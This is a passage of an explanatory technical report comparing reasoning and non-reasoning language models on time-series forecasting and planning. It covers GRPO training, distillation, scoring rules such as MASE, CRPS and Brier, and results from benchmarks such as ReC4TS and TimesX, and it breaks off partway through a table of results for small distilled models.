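# Do reasoning language models forecast and plan better than non-reasoning ones?

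## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is ordinary text in which the model works through the problem, often checking a step or dropping an approach. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published both its weights and an account of its training. These models score far higher than their predecessors in competition mathematics and programming. Results so far also show large gains in planning, where a model must find a valid plan, but mixed results and some losses in forecasting, where it must predict numbers or give probabilities for future events.

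Much depends on what a study sets the reasoning model against, and on which score it uses.

### From direct answers to trained reasoning

Every model discussed here begins as a base model in the technical sense, a network trained to continue text from web pages and books. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning. They first fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using 1.5 million such examples. They then usually apply some reinforcement learning that favours helpful answers. The resulting model can answer a forecasting question with just a number. Most people who ask whether reasoning models beat "base models" are referring to these instruction-tuned models, which this report calls non-reasoning counterparts.

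A user can make an instruction-tuned model write intermediate steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or by including a few worked examples. This technique, called prompted chain of thought, changes the model's output but not its weights, so the way the model works through a problem still depends on its earlier training.

Trained reasoning changes the weights. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure, beginning with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The developers took DeepSeek-V3-Base and gave it problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward and a wrong one earned nothing, with a further reward for placing the reasoning between the required markers. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared the reward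 $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the formatting reward, each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem affects training much more than a routine success on an easy one.

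R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer and began to include self-checks and new attempts at a problem, which nobody had demonstrated to it during this stage, although DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a good deal of worked mathematics and code. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, a large round of fine-tuning in the middle, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

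R1's developers trained it on reasoning problems that comprised about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, with no category for forecasting. They left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check whether they were correct.

Distillation achieves a similar result with less compute. The developers of a large reasoning model collect its chains of thought and fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them R1-style reasoning, to fine-tune models from the Qwen and Llama families. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that this transfers R1's outputs to the smaller models without running reinforcement learning on them. Distillation works well in mathematics, where a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024,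 against 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning. But the distilled model has learned only by imitating a good reasoner, without feedback on its own attempts.

### Four comparisons, and what each leaves open

The simplest experiment gives one instruction-tuned model the same question with and without a request for a chain of thought. Keeping the weights fixed is a strength, but the experiment measures the effect of a prompt and is weak evidence about trained reasoning. The effect can also be small. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3 a score of 40.5% with a chain of thought and 37.6% without, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored slightly lower with one (33.4%) than without (34.2%). Leaving out the request also doesn't guarantee a direct answer, since many chat models write out steps unasked. To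 address this, *Thinking Inertia* (2026) defines six settings, which range from reasoning mode switched on, through reasoning off with "Think step by step" added, to a setting in which the experimenters write the start of the answer and the model only fills in a blank.

Many recent models have a switch for thinking, so a study can run the same weights with it on and off. However, turning thinking off often removes only part of the reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. It scored 63% with thinking on and 24% with thinking off, but with thinking off it still wrote about 4,060 tokens (word fragments) per problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, wrote about 1,730 and scored 7%. The researchers also used another language model to classify the "off" answers of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning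 in the visible text of 92–100% of them. They then trained their own versions from one base model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the version with a switch scored 77% with thinking off, while a version trained without long chains of thought scored 53%. Turning thinking off therefore removes some of the writing but leaves much of what the model learned from reasoning training. A difference measured this way, whether a gain or a loss, is probably smaller than the full effect of that training.

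Reasoning cannot always be turned off completely in commercial models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) treats the lowest setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash as minimal thinking, because the model still reasons a little there, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer even that setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, could not disable reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.7, so they ran them at their lowest effort. For these models, an "on versus off" experiment actually compares reasoning budgets, the number of tokens a model may use for thinking before it must answer.

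Sibling models share a base model but differ in post-training. The pair researchers use most often is DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base and score 39.2% and 79.8% on AIME 2024. However, V3 also had some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. The report also found that adding such data to the older DeepSeek-V2.5 raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and nearly doubled the length of its answers. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore compares a model that had some reasoning training with one that had much more. The two also differ in their other post-training, and V3 is better at following formatting instructions. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses five sibling pairs, including thinking and instruct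 versions of Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. It treats a sixth pair separately because the non-reasoning model is a raw base model, so the comparison combines the effects of instruction tuning and reasoning training.

The last common design compares a distilled reasoning model with an instruct model of the same size. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this with five R1-distilled models. Their responses averaged 27.6 sentences, against 14.4 for the baselines, and contained more backtracking and more statements of uncertainty. However, some distilled models did not start from the instruct model they are compared with. Also, about three quarters of DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning samples concern mathematics or code, so if a distilled model forecasts badly, the cause may be the chain of thought or the narrow range of its fine-tuning data.

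A comparison across product generations is weaker than any of these. GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. They differ in training data, post-training and knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data ends), and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of reasoning. The later cutoff alone helps with forecasting, as Levy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which introduces a set of Korean professional exams, leaves out even the closer pairing of GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's o-series, because nobody outside the company knows whether they share an architecture. The study instead takes models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, such as Qwen3 and Claude 3.7, and runs them in both modes. It also includes one distilled model,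 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

In all of these designs, the reasoning model nearly always uses more computation per question, which confounds the comparison. A fair rival might be its non-reasoning counterpart with self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one, or the median if they are numbers. In mathematics, this leaves most of the gap in place. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a majority vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% from single attempts. The same may not hold for forecasting, where the median of many noisy guesses is often a decent guess.

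### Three tasks

In **number-series forecasting**, the model sees past values, such as 10, 12, 11, 13, and predicts the next two. The comparison models include time-series foundation models such as Chronos and TimesFM, which are pretrained on many number series rather than mainly on prose. Some tests also include text about an event that will affect the series. A model may correctly explain the event's effect on the numbers without its forecast improving, a failure known as the execution gap.

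One forecasting task is to give the probability of an event. For Levy's example, "Will Donald Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?", the model might answer 60%. Researchers can test this on past events if the outcome came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but a model that can search the web freely may find the answer there.

**Finding a plan.** *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models in two domains. One is Blocksworld, a toy world in which a hand stacks coloured blocks on a table. The hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. For example, a problem might start with a red block and a blue block on the table and an orange block on top of the red one. The goal is to build a tower with red on blue and blue on orange.

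A plan that works is:

1. unstack orange from red
2. put down orange
3. pick up blue
4. stack blue on orange
5. pick up red
6. stack red on blue

Putting red on blue as soon as red is free achieves half of the goal but blocks the other half, because the hand cannot pick up blue while red is on top of it.

To check plans automatically, researchers write the problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. A problem consists of a domain (the facts that can hold and the actions available), an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Putting down a block looks roughly like this:

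```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

A program called a validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions aren't met, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it applies the action's effects, and after the last action it checks whether the goal holds. The usual score is the share of problems for which the model's plan passes. A plan can pass even if it has unnecessary steps. In one sample that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 used six steps where four would have been enough, and the validator accepted the plan. They test separately whether models can find an optimal plan.

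### Scoring a forecast

The oldest measure for number series is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If the model above forecasts 14 and 15 and the outcomes are 13 and 16, both errors have size 1 and the MSE is 1. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. MSE also depends on units, so a series recorded in grams gets an MSE a million times that of the same series in kilograms, and averaging MSE over unrelated series makes little sense.

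The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids this. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), after showing that earlier unit-free measures could have an undefined mean or need several forecasts of the same series. MASE divides the average absolute error of the forecast by the average error of a naive method on the history, where the naive method predicts that each value will equal the one before:

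$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the history, $h$ the number of values to forecast, $y_t$ the true value and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast. In the example, the history 10, 12, 11, 13 changes by 2, 1 and 2, an average of 5/3. The forecast errors average 1, so the MASE is 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6.

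A MASE below 1 usually, but not always, means the forecast was better than the naive method's, because MASE uses the naive method's error on the history, not on the period being forecast. Repeating the last value, 13, for both future points would have given errors of 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. The model's average error is 0.67 times that, which is still good but differs from its MASE. For series with a yearly or weekly pattern, the naive method often repeats the value from one year or week earlier.

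Some models give a whole probability distribution instead of one number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles these:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and the second term is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $x$ and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a memo from the European weather centre ECMWF, notes that many users find the score unintuitive, so an example may help. If a model gives equal chances to 12 and 14, and the outcome is 13, then between 12 and 14 the forecast probability is 0.5 and the second term is 0 or 1. The squared gap is therefore 0.25 over a length of 2, and the CRPS is 0.5. A model that put all its probability on 14 would score 1, which is its absolute error.

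The CRPS is closely related to the Brier score, which is used for yes/no events. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the software package scoringrules, describes the CRPS as the sum of the Brier scores for the question "will the value exceed this threshold?" over every possible threshold. The Brier score is the mean of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 60% forecast for the 2024 election scores 0.16 because Trump won; it would have scored 0.36 if he had lost. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

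Some papers use another version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options and so runs from 0 to 2. A 50% guess on a yes/no question then scores 0.5, because "yes" and "no" each contribute 0.25. Chen and colleagues use this version. One of their models has an overall score of 0.343, which would be worse than a coin flip on the usual scale but is better than one on theirs. Comparing Brier scores from different papers therefore requires checking which version each paper uses.

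Both the Brier score and the CRPS are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Calibration is a narrower virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. In Levy's data, events to which R1 gave 60–70% happened only about half the time. Good calibration does not require much insight, however: someone who knows that 35% of all questions resolve "yes" and answers 35% to every one of them is calibrated and nearly useless.

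### A plan can be checked at once, a forecast cannot

The last term in that formula, $q(1-q)$, reflects a difference between planning and forecasting that no scoring rule removes. A validator can check a Blocksworld plan as soon as the model writes it, and will give the same verdict every time. A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and the outcome is partly random. Levy therefore places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability".

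The correct forecast that a fair die will land on six is 1/6, which has an expected Brier score of 0.139. A forecast of 0% has a worse expected score, 0.167, but it scores better whenever the die doesn't land on six, which is five rolls out of six on average. It takes about 80 rolls before the expected advantage of the correct forecast is even twice its standard error. For this reason alone, a benchmark with a few dozen forecasting questions can easily rank two models in the wrong order. Scoring a few dozen plans doesn't involve this kind of luck.

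The same randomness affects training. GRPO strengthens whichever attempts earned the most reward, and after a roll of six those are the attempts that forecast 100%. Levy tested how much this hurts by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One condition based the reward on the true answer, while another treated that answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 0 or 100 by a weighted coin flip. After 512 problems, the model reached about 75% accuracy with true answers and about 65% with coin flips, no better than the roughly 67.5% it reached when rewarded only for correct formatting. The test covers one small model and a short run. Levy later added that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is known to damage calibration and probably made the coin-flip results worse than they would otherwise have been.

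## Do reasoning models predict number series more accurately?

Reasoning models have shown no consistent advantage in predicting number series. Two benchmarks each compared three pairs of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, and the reasoning model did worse in four of the six comparisons. Other studies report impressive forecasts from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not run its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on the same series.

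### Three pairs of models on eight series

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on their ReC4TS benchmark in *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*. Psychologists call fast thinking "System 1" and deliberate thinking "System 2", and "zero-shot" means the models weren't trained on the series they had to forecast.

The benchmark has weekly and monthly series from eight domains: agriculture, climate, the economy, energy, flu, security, employment and traffic. The prompt lists 96 past values with their dates, and the model has to predict the next three or six months. In half of the cases, the prompt also includes short summaries of web pages from the same dates. This gives 32 cases for comparing each pair of models (eight series, two forecast lengths, with and without text). Liu and colleagues ran every case three times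 and reported the average MSE with its standard deviation.

The pairs were GPT-4o and o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that make the non-reasoning models use more computation per forecast: a prompted chain of thought, self-consistency, and self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own forecast. The table gives the paper's own count of how often each method had a lower error than the plain non-reasoning model.

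| Method | GPT-4o (of 32) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (of 32) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 32) | All (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model instead | 5 | 8 | 18 | 31 (32%) |
| Prompted chain of thought | 10 | 18 | 16 | 44 (46%) |
| Self-correction | 12 | 15 | 19 | 46 (48%) |
| Self-consistency | 21 | 21 | 20 | 62 (65%) |

Switching to the reasoning model reduced accuracy more often than it improved it, except with DeepSeek's models. Asking for a chain of thought made little difference overall. Only self-consistency improved accuracy more often than it reduced it with all three models, probably because combining several guesses cancels some of their errors. These counts ignore the size of the errors, though, and self-consistency made them much larger in two cases. It raised GPT-4o's MSE from 0.365 to 33.7 on six-month energy forecasts with text, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.414 to 94.3 on six-month traffic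 forecasts without text.

The OpenAI pair is also a poor match. OpenAI launched o1-mini as a small, cheap model, so its losses to GPT-4o may come from its size.

### Noise and repeated scores

Each average is rough because it comes from only three runs. For example, o1-mini's MSE on the six-month traffic forecast with text was 1.482, with a standard deviation of 1.788. A stricter count includes only the cases where the two models' averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. For GPT-4o and o1-mini, 9 of the 32 cases remain, and GPT-4o has the lower error in all 9. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lower error in all 17 cases that remain against its thinking version. For V3 and R1, 10 cases remain, and R1 has the lower error in 7, all six-month forecasts.

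The losses of o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are hard to attribute to chance, but R1's lead is slight and could be chance. A fair coin lands heads 18 or more times in 32 tosses about 30% of the time. Even this comparison overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 32 cases use the same eight series in all four settings and so are not independent.

Some of the scores are also suspicious because they are identical across models and settings. On the three-month economy forecast, o1-mini scored 0.583 both with and without text, and R1 scored 0.583 without it. On three-month traffic, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.201 in both settings, as did V3 with text. On six-month traffic, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and V3 both scored 0.414 in both settings. Each of these scores had a standard deviation of 0.001 over three runs, the smallest in the tables.

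Models that each worked out their own forecast would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so these models probably all used the same trivial forecast, such as repeating the last value. The scoring software may instead have filled in a default when it could not use an answer. That would better fit the employment series, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.002 on the three-month forecast without text and its thinking version scored 0.311, again with almost no spread.

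These repeats affect the win counts. Two of o1-mini's five wins are repeated scores on the economy series (0.583 over three months and 0.359 over six). One of R1's 18 wins is the same 0.359, and three more are on traffic, where V3 had the repeated score. In such cases the benchmark mostly measures how well a trivial forecast happened to do that season.

### Did R1's training algorithm make the difference?

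Liu and colleagues attribute R1's better record to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train it. They argue that GRPO suits forecasting because it rewards only outcomes and does not depend on labelled reasoning steps, which nobody can write correctly for an uncertain future. They contrast it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which they say OpenAI used for o1-mini.

One weakness of this argument is that OpenAI has not published how it trained o1-mini. Another is that a focus on outcomes comes from the choice of reward, since developers can reward only the final answer with either PPO or GRPO. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the score an attempt should get. PPO trains a second model to do this, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts.

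R1's record also looks good mainly because V3 was a weak baseline. R1 did worse against other companies' non-reasoning models. On the same 32 cases, its error was lower than GPT-4o's in 13 and lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash's in only 7. If GRPO had made R1 good at forecasting, R1 should have beaten these models more often.

The version of *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* listed for the 2026 ICML conference makes a weaker claim. According to its abstract, GRPO-style training may be promising, but differences in model family and training data confound the comparison. The abstract also reports new results for hybrid reasoning, where low to moderate effort often gave the best trade-off, but does not name the models.

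### A larger test with protection against leakage

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a benchmark released in July 2026. TimesX is much larger than ReC4TS, and Haoxin Liu led both. It contains 190 real series in 19 domains. Most are weekly counts of Google searches for topics such as air travel or Christmas gifts, and the rest are daily commodity prices and exchange rates. The model receives 96 past values and predicts the next 12.

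Each series comes with four kinds of text: a short description, upcoming holidays, a summary of how related series have moved, and dated news events. Language-model agents gather the events. One proposes events that might explain peaks in the series, another checks them against web pages, a third looks for missing details, and the last writes the final description or discards the event. The prompt includes only the ten most recent events announced before the forecast period begins. In a manual check of 50 events, 94% had exactly the right date and 2% had a date that was too early, which could leak future information.

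TimesX reports a normalised form of MASE. For each series $i$, it divides the model's MASE, summed over all forecast windows $w$, by that of a seasonal naive method on the same windows. It then takes the geometric mean over the $D$ series:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\sum_w \text{MASE}_{i,w}(\text{model})}{\sum_w \text{MASE}_{i,w}(\text{naive})}\right)^{1/D}$$

If a model has half the naive method's error on one series and 80% of it on another, its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$. A score below 1 always means that the model beat the naive method over the forecast period, which isn't true of an ordinary MASE. But the naive method is easy to beat on the weekly series, because it repeats the last four weeks and ignores the time of year.

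To see how much memorised data matters, Liu and colleagues compared forecasts for periods before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff they give for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On the search series, Gemini's score worsened from 0.514 to 0.594 and V3's from 0.606 to 0.681. The scores of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, two time-series foundation models that had not trained on these series in either period, changed by less than 2%, so the language models' worse scores can't be explained by the later months being harder to predict.

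This casts some doubt on ReC4TS, which treated October 2023 as the cutoff for all of its models and may have tested the Gemini and DeepSeek models on months covered by their training data. A reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart would probably share that advantage, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute errors than for the comparison between the two models.

To test reasoning models, the TimesX team used only forecasts that start after January 2025, later than every model's cutoff. The table also shows each model's published scores on four tests of other skills. Lower is better for error, and higher is better for the other columns.

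| Model | TimesX error | Facts (SimpleQA) | Long context (MRCR) | Maths (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 6.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.61 | 51.1 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 21.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.75 | 27.8 | 32.0 | 73.7 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 55.7 |
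| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.78 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 81.3 |

GPT-5's error was 6% lower than GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 14% higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and R1's was 8% higher than V3's.

The OpenAI and Google pairs both compare models from different product generations. GPT-5's later training cutoff (September 2024 versus October 2023) may have helped it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar advantage over its predecessor and still did worse.

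V3 and R1 are the only pair known to share a base model, and R1 did worse than V3 on TimesX, although it had been slightly ahead in ReC4TS. The TimesX result deserves more weight because ReC4TS has only eight series. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of 10 to 40 series from TimesX, scores varied so much that the models' ranges overlapped and their ranking could change. The TimesX result also gives little reason to think GRPO improves forecasting.

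The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, and reasoning models have improved a lot since then. GPT-5's result at least shows that a strong reasoning model can also forecast well.

### Facts and long context, or mathematics?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the table that forecasting with text depends on factual knowledge and handling long inputs, and depends little on the mathematics and science skills that reasoning training emphasises. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MRCR tests whether a model can find a particular item in a long conversation. Both skills plausibly matter in TimesX because the prompt mixes 96 numbers with holidays, related series and news, and the model has to pick out what is relevant.

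A rank correlation makes the pattern easier to judge. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranking the six models by forecasting accuracy and by each of the other skills gives:

- long context: 0.94
- facts: 0.60
- science: −0.09
- mathematics: −0.14

The correlation with long context is striking, because two random rankings of six models would agree that closely less than 1% of the time. The evidence for a correlation with facts is weak, because random rankings would agree as closely about one time in eight.

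Six models from three companies are too few to prove much, however. GPT-5 is best in every column, and removing it completely changes the result for mathematics. The other five models rank in exactly the opposite order on AIME and on forecasting, a correlation of −1. This doesn't show that mathematical skill makes forecasts worse, because two of the five are reasoning models that do well in mathematics and forecast badly, and any other difference between them and the other three could produce the same correlation.

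R1 may have forecast worse than V3 because its post-training weakened its ability to use long inputs. Both started from the same base model, but R1 scored 18.0 on MRCR, a long-context test, while V3 scored 33.8. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both models the same series with shorter and longer prompts. If it is right, the gap in forecast accuracy should shrink as the prompts get shorter.

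### A different benchmark can reverse the ranking

Across all of TimesX, language models given the text did about as well as the best foundation model given only numbers. For forecasts from July 2024 onwards, GPT-4o scored 0.643, TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.645 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.650. Averaging the TimesFM and Gemini forecasts gave the best result, 0.619.

Liu and colleagues also tried having a language model reason about an existing forecast. In their CodeRev method, Gemini critiques TimesFM's forecast using the text, then writes a program to adjust it. CodeRev scored 0.713, worse than the unrevised TimesFM forecast. Having Gemini revise the numbers directly scored 0.653, also slightly worse than the unrevised forecast.

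The order is reversed on CiK, an earlier benchmark whose texts specify exactly how a series will change. In the part of CiK that gives information about the future, CodeRev had a MASE of 0.24, Gemini 0.32 and TimesFM 0.70. A model that follows the instructions in such a text will almost certainly improve the forecast, and a program is a convenient way to apply them. These texts are more precise than real news, which rarely gives the size of a future price rise.

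The advantage of language models on CiK comes largely from tasks in which the text reveals the answer. Where the text describes causal relationships instead, TimesFM was slightly ahead with 0.73, against 0.76 for CodeRev and 0.77 for Gemini. A benchmark whose text reveals the answer could easily favour reasoning models too, since they are good at working through explicit conditions.

Text can still help a great deal when a model can apply the relevant fact without a long calculation or a chain of thought. The date of Christmas is such a fact, and on searches for "Christmas gifts", Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.098 and TimesFM 0.306.

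One problem with revision seems to be that models change the forecasts too much. In a smaller test on the last three forecasts of each series, Liu and colleagues showed Gemini one earlier example and said it could leave the forecast unchanged if unsure. Its score improved from 0.782 to 0.707, slightly better than the simple average of TimesFM and Gemini (0.712) on the same forecasts.

### Strong results without a non-reasoning control

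The strongest evidence for reasoning models comes from two studies of DeepSeek-R1. *FIDEL-TS* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on solar power in Calgary, renewable power in Germany and traffic speeds in New York. The models saw 360 hours of data and predicted the next day or week, with or without weather forecasts. R1 had the lowest error of the language models in 11 of the 12 cases.

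R1 also made better use of the text. Giving it weather forecasts reduced its error in five of six comparisons and nearly halved its MSE on week-long traffic predictions, from 2.154 to 1.138. The same information increased Qwen3-14B's error in five of six. In the examples that Xu and colleagues examined, R1 compared past weather with past values and used the relationship to estimate how the coming weather would affect future values.

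But the study has no suitable control. It compared R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with general-purpose Qwen models that have 14 billion, and one of these, Qwen3-14B, also has a thinking mode. V3 would have been a better control because it is as large as R1, and it might have used the weather forecasts just as well. Even R1 beat only some of the specialised forecasting models that Xu and colleagues trained on these series, and the other language models did worse than R1.

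Memorisation is unlikely to explain R1's success here, because the data come from sources that require a login and so are less likely to appear in a training set. A strict cutoff date would guard against memorisation better, since much of the data, which runs to early 2025, is older than R1.

Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, reported even stronger results. Their method, TimeReasoner, prompts R1 to reason its way to a forecast from the raw values, their dates and a description of the data. They compared it with nine other methods, most of them neural networks trained on the series being forecast. TimeReasoner had the lowest MSE on five of the ten datasets and tied for the lowest on a sixth. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, its MSE was 5.45 and the next best was 6.82. It did badly on VitalDB, which contains measurements from a surgical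 patient. Its MSE there was 79.5, compared with 50.7 for the best method, PatchTST.

This is a strong result for a model with no training on these series, but it doesn't show that reasoning was responsible. Wang and colleagues tried their method only with other reasoning models, such as o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and never with V3. They also compared it with LLMTime, an older method in which a language model continues a list of numbers. LLMTime did much worse on most datasets, but it also uses a different model and prompt from TimeReasoner, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

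R1's training data may also have included the answers. The transformer data run from 2016 to 2018, the exchange rates from 1990 to 2016 and the wind measurements from 2020 to 2021, and researchers have used several of these datasets for years. Xu and colleagues give the transformer data as an example of a public dataset that language models may have been trained on.

One of TimeReasoner's experiments is consistent with memorisation but doesn't confirm it. When Wang and colleagues removed the dates from the wind data, the MSE rose from 1,557 to 3,278. Moving all the dates backwards raised it to 2,195, and rescaling the values raised it to 2,077. A model that had memorised the data would need the true dates and values to recognise it. But a model forecasting without memorised data also needs the time of day and the units, so the same results would follow if R1 had never seen the series. Testing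 R1 and V3 on data from after R1's cutoff would address both problems. In TimesX, which comes close to such a test, R1 did worse than V3.

### Understanding a series is a different task

Reasoning models do have an advantage in answering questions about a series. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,424 such questions, some about trends and seasonal patterns, others about what caused a change or what would have happened under different conditions. On multiple-choice and true/false questions about real series, thinking made both GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B more accurate on every type of question, with the largest gains on those that required reasoning about time.

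Thinking was less useful when the answer was a number. On questions about artificial series, scored with a 10% tolerance, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with thinking fell from 47% to 40% on series with stable statistical properties and from 50% to 40% on series whose properties changed partway through. It improved only on questions about a particular stretch of the series, from 7% to 20%. Yin and colleagues did not test forecasting. Their benchmark tests whether a model can describe a series, which may be of little help in predicting the next value.

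## Do small distilled reasoning models lose accuracy?

Small distilled reasoning models often forecast and plan worse than instruction-tuned models of the same size, most clearly at 8 billion parameters or fewer. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because the distilled models often differ from the instruction-tuned ones in other ways too, and some fail because they never reach an answer.

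### Seven datasets, two sizes

In *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether adding text to a series of numbers improves forecasts. A journal published the paper in 2026 as *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, but the figures here come from the 2025 version.

In a side experiment, the researchers compared two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters, against Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same sizes. They prompted all the models, including the Qwen ones, to work in steps by analysing the history, considering the text and then forecasting. Each model forecast each series three times.

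The table shows how much the error changed when the distilled model replaced Qwen, calculated from the errors Zhang and colleagues published. MAE is mean absolute error, and a plus sign means the distilled model did worse.

| Dataset | MAE, 1.5B | MSE, 1.5B | MAE, 7B | MSE, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | +13% | +34% | −1% | −2% |
| Weather | +20% | +172% | +8% | +30% |
| Environment | +19% | +236% | +11% | +25% |
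| Medical | +197% | −49% | +7% | +19% |
| Paris traffic | +61% | +159% | −32% | −51% |
| Melbourne solar power | +3,062% | +2,509% | +11% | +291% |
| London electricity | +717% | +23% | +5% | +25% |

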